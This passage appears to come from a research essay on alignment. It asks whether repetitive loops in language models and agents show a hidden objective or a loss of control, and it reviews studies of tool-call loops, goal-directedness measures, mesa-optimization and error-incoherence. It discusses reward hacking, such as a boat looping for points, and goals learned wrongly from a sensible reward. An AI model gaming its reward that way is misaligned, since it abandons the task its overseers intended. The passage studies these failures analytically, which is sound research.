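The clearest result comes from tool calls. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B kept proposing repeated calls in about 70 percent of tasks, even when the program blocked them, and that training the agent on its own loops cut this rate to 13.6 percent.

The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* goes through a similar test whenever its program skips a repeated call and inserts a warning. The paper gives no figures for how often the warning was enough to stop the repetition.

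In plain text generation, after Lazaridis and colleagues trained verbatim loops out of Qwen3.5-4B, most of the outputs still ran to the token limit. This is not good evidence that the model aims never to finish, because a model that can't complete its list will fail to finish whatever it does. Blocking one route to a result and checking whether the model still reaches it is informative only if the result is hard to reach by accident.

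Nobody seems to have closed off the lagoon to see whether the boat looks for another group of targets or keeps steering into the barrier.

### What the loop earns

For rewards on each reasoning step, researchers tested directly whether the reward favors repetition by padding correct solutions by hand, which raised their scores. The boat's higher score is also good evidence that its loop served the reward. In plain text generation, the training objective rewards only predicting what people wrote, not looping.

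Chen and colleagues' results allow a partial check for tool calls. When they trained Qwen3-8B to prefer successful runs to failed ones, the share of runs with loops fell from 57.3 to 34.7 percent, although the agent solved hardly any more tasks. Adding a penalty for each repeat during reinforcement learning lowered the share to 15.0 percent. These experiments show that rewarding success works against these loops, the opposite of what happened with the boat, but they don't show what the model's original training favored.

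Answer thrashing gives a mixed answer, since training rewarded the wrong final number but had no reason to reward the failed corrections before it.

### Skill inside the loop

The boat timed its turns to hit the targets as they reappeared. A text loop also requires an ability, because the model has to copy a passage accurately thousands of times, so accuracy alone is too weak a standard for distinguishing another objective from lost control. The standard should also require adjusting to changes in a way that keeps the loop going.

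To be evidence of another objective, the competence a model keeps while looping also has to serve the loop. Claude Opus 4.6 kept doing correct algebra while it was thrashing, but its algebra led to 24, not to the 48 that the loop produced. The paraphrasing models wrote good paraphrases throughout, but that was their task.

This is the least tested of the four questions. Most of the existing evidence comes from observing systems without intervening. An experimenter could move the boat's targets slightly each lap and measure how quickly the agent adapts, or change the format of a tool's results and see whether an agent adjusts its repeated call.

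### Changing the noise or the memory

Researchers have run this test more often than the others. Random sampling prevents most loops in plain text, and deleting the stored data for repeated passages usually stops a loop that has started. In agents, deletion can also have the opposite effect, since removing the record of a call made Qwen3-8B far more likely to repeat it.

The way a program shortens an agent's history also affects how often the agent loops. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs with its full history. Two text-compression methods, ACON and LLMLingua-2, raised the rate to 46.3 and 46.7 percent, and cutting off older history raised it to 65.3 percent. The task and its rewards were the same in every case, so a change of objective can't explain the increases.

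*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* tested both kinds of change as repairs:

| Model | Loop rate, unchanged | With adaptive temperature | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Both repairs helped, but most of the loops remained. Oddly, summaries reduced looping here but increased it in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps a summary helps when it removes a history full of repeats, but hurts when it removes the one record that would have prevented a repeat.

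The noise test gives stronger evidence against an objective than for one. If a little noise ends a loop for good, an objective behind it is unlikely, because a system with that objective should return to the loop once the noise stops. A loop that survives the noise is only weak evidence of an objective. Qwen3-8B looped slightly more with random sampling than without it, but a sufficiently strong habit would produce the same result.

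### Can any loop count as success?

The objection that any behavior is optimal for some objective applies to all four tests. For a text loop, the obvious candidate objectives are producing probable text and repetition itself.

Producing probable text is unlikely to be the objective behind a loop, because stopping early would usually give a more probable result. Maximizing repetition is also unlikely, because a model with that objective would repeat something very short from the first token. Real loops usually begin after a stretch of ordinary text, and the repeated passage can be 25 tokens long.

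Refining the aim to "write ordinary text for a while, then this sentence forever" makes it fit perfectly, but only because it then restates the behavior it is supposed to explain. We need a way to tell when attributing a goal adds something to a description of the behavior.

### When a goal predicts better than a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, work out the same kind of comparison between agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues used for goal misgeneralization. Their agents pursue a goal with occasional mistakes. They give each explanation a prior probability of one half, so by Bayes' rule

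P(agent | actions) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)),

where M is the probability that an explanation assigns to the observed actions, averaged over all the goals or rules it allows.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The possible rules depended only on the last move and what was directly in front of the triangle, which makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each. The table gives −ln M, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

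| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Running in circles is better explained by fixed rules (the device explanation) than by pursuit of a goal (the agent explanation), with odds of more than 250 million to one. In a small square circuit, four rules such as "after moving up, move right" predict every step. None of the four goals makes circling more likely, so the agent explanation does worse than blind guessing, which would have a log loss of 25 × ln 4, or 34.7.

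The other paths show that an agent doesn't have to be efficient or keep the same goal. The detour to the blue balloon still counts as goal-directed. So does the path that changes direction halfway, if the agent explanation allows for a change of goal (the path scores 92.14 if it doesn't). By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku could have been an agent that switched from running a business to demanding a refund.

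The permitted goals did not include "keep circling". If they had, the agent explanation would also have predicted the circles well. Orseau and colleagues address this problem in general by assigning a prior weight of 2^−n to each n-bit description, so a goal that merely spells out the behavior has no advantage over a rule that does the same.

A thermostat is a borderline case, about as much an agent as a device, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally short. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is more clearly an agent. It can choose strong moves without looking ahead, but a full mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Likewise, the aim of collecting points could predict the boat's moves better than any rule of similar length, even if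 its network never calculates points.

For a text loop, the rule "copy the token from one round earlier" predicts everything that follows. The objective "print this sentence as often as possible" predicts nothing more and takes longer to state, because it includes the sentence. The length of a description depends on the language used, so some comparisons will be too close to call, but the copying rule is clearly shorter here.

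### How much does the goal explain?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the same idea into a score. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and runs toward it 80 percent of the time. To predict the mouse from the goal of getting cheese, they use

p(toward the cheese) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)),

where β expresses how reliably the mouse pursues it. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random. The best fit here is β = ln 2, which gives exactly 80 percent. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction, minus the average under random guessing:

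0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Now suppose a mouse always turns left. It is completely predictable and gets the cheese half the time, but it scores 0 for cheese, as a stuck system should. If the proposed goal is to turn left, however, it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system without randomness is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, and say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little. They propose considering only goals about something other than the actions, such as the state of the world. For a model that only writes text, this leaves very few goals that a loop could serve.

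The score also explains why never finishing a task is weak evidence of an aim. MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, even the best possible behavior scored lower for reaching it, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. Failing to finish is like an extremely large goal area, since a great many ways of acting would lead to it.

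They tested the score only on small grids. Computing it requires running different behaviors in the same environment, so a transcript isn't enough, and the calculation may be intractable for anything complicated. Nobody appears to have computed it yet for a loop in a language model.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such score can be objective. In one example, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. No path is better than another, so a determined search looks the same as wandering. The same problem arises with retries toward an unreachable goal, such as producing a seahorse emoji. The practical answer is to make the goal reachable, for example by putting cheese in the grid, and see whether the system reaches it.

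They also point out that goals can be broad or narrow. The accounting agent might have been trying to correct the record, or only to get its formatting tool to run without an error. Both goals predict the same 15,000 calls, and their predictions differ only once the agent has another way to correct the record. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model of the system fits, not a property of the system itself. That seems right, but some models fit far better than others, as the circles on the grid show.

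### Controllers that do not plan

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Most looping models show no sign of such a search, but that alone may not settle whether they have lost control or are following another objective.

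Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* argues that the definition covers only one kind of optimization. A route planner can compare many routes before choosing one, which Demski calls selection. A thermostat can act only on the actual room as the temperature changes, which he calls control. Demski later called the learned versions mesa-search and mesa-control.

A learned controller can therefore steer toward the wrong result without planning anything. The boat could easily be such a controller. A diagnosis can also be only so precise, because a controller need not contain a description of its goal. People can rate its performance by several standards, and no single standard is the correct one.

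They can disturb the system and see which quantity it restores, as with the two ovens in the cooling kitchen. There is little evidence of this kind for text loops, because Duan and colleagues tried only a large disturbance.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoid identifying goals altogether. They run a model at least 30 times on the same task and ask how consistent its errors are. Their starting point is a standard formula:

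error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the runs, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A value of 0 means the errors are entirely systematic, as they would be if the model consistently pursued a wrong goal. A value of 1 means they are entirely inconsistent.

On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, they score each run by which automatic tests the code passes. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Error-incoherence is therefore 0 for a test that never passes and close to 1 for one that nearly always passes.

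Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The more the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. This also held within a single question, where longer attempts had similar accuracy to shorter ones but much less consistent errors. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again.

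Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones. The second trend was noisy, and Llama 3 didn't show it on one of the two question sets.

### Language models as dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues argue that we should expect inconsistent errors. A language model is a dynamical system, which means its state changes step by step according to a rule. Only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems reliably optimize one fixed objective, so developers have to train a model to behave like an optimizer. Small deviations also build up over a long run unless something corrects them.

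The first part of this argument fits the loops well, since a rule applied repeatedly to its own output can cycle without any goal. The second part proves less. Critics replied that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, yet training produces them because it doesn't pick systems at random. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said that was the point, since nearly every useful property takes work to achieve. This leaves open whether consistent pursuit of a goal takes more work than the properties developers already achieve, and companies are working hard to build agents that can pursue a goal for days.

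### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would count as 99.9 percent incoherent, although it almost never fails. Critics also noted that a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. Hägele and colleagues agreed about the broken model and made it clearer that they measure only how error divides between bias and variance. After critics objected that the paper had emphasized the cases in which larger models did worse, they also revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

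Another objection applies to comparing longer and shorter attempts. For some questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two answers, while a long one can lead to any answer. The extra variance in the longer attempts would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. This is hard to rule out with the published experiments.

Variance can also be part of a good strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent is to choose at random, so a system with a clear goal can behave differently from one round to the next.

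One commentator suggested that many inconsistent errors arise because a model loses track of information from early in its context. The proposed test is to repeat that information just before the decision. If the model then acts correctly, the lost information caused the error, rather than the model's aims. Chen and colleagues did something similar with the record of a tool call.

### A loop that fails the same way every time

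Suppose a model gets stuck in the same loop in each of 100 greedy runs. Its errors have no variance, so the measure counts them as entirely systematic, although the loop serves no evident goal. With a single pass-or-fail test, several very different situations get the same result:

| What happens in 100 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All get stuck in the same loop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
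| All fail, each in a different way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All skillfully pursue a wrong goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 succeed and 40 get stuck | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

The last row could be the same model as the first, with the same weights and training, run at a higher temperature. Its errors would then have gone from fully systematic to mostly inconsistent. This change is more informative than either score because it would show that noise alone can get the model out of the loop. A system that skillfully pursues a wrong goal should keep failing at moderate temperatures. Systematic failure at every temperature would still be ambiguous, since the model might be unable to do the task.

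Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into the gap between a model's average behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. This separates the boat, whose training objective was wrong, from the greedy loop. But it puts the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal from a sensible reward, in the same category as the loop.

A SWE-bench run ends after 250 messages or an hour, and a run that reaches either limit counts as having changed nothing, so an agent that loops until the limit gets the same score as one that never started. If all 30 runs loop like this, the error is pure bias, and if only some do, part of it becomes variance. In the multiple-choice tests, an answer that the program can't read counts as an equal guess among the options. In the comparison of model families, this happened only with Llama 3 and Gemma 3. When the researchers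 asked the commercial models for probabilities, at most 1.8 percent of the answers had the wrong format, so unfinished loops can have had little effect on those results.

In one experiment by Hägele and colleagues, some models do get stuck. They trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function, then let each network continue from its own output with greedy decoding. The smaller networks followed the correct path up to a point and then stalled. Error-incoherence rose along the path for every network, but because the smaller ones stopped moving, their variance fell and their error-incoherence leveled off at a lower value. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues take as a sign that models learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably.
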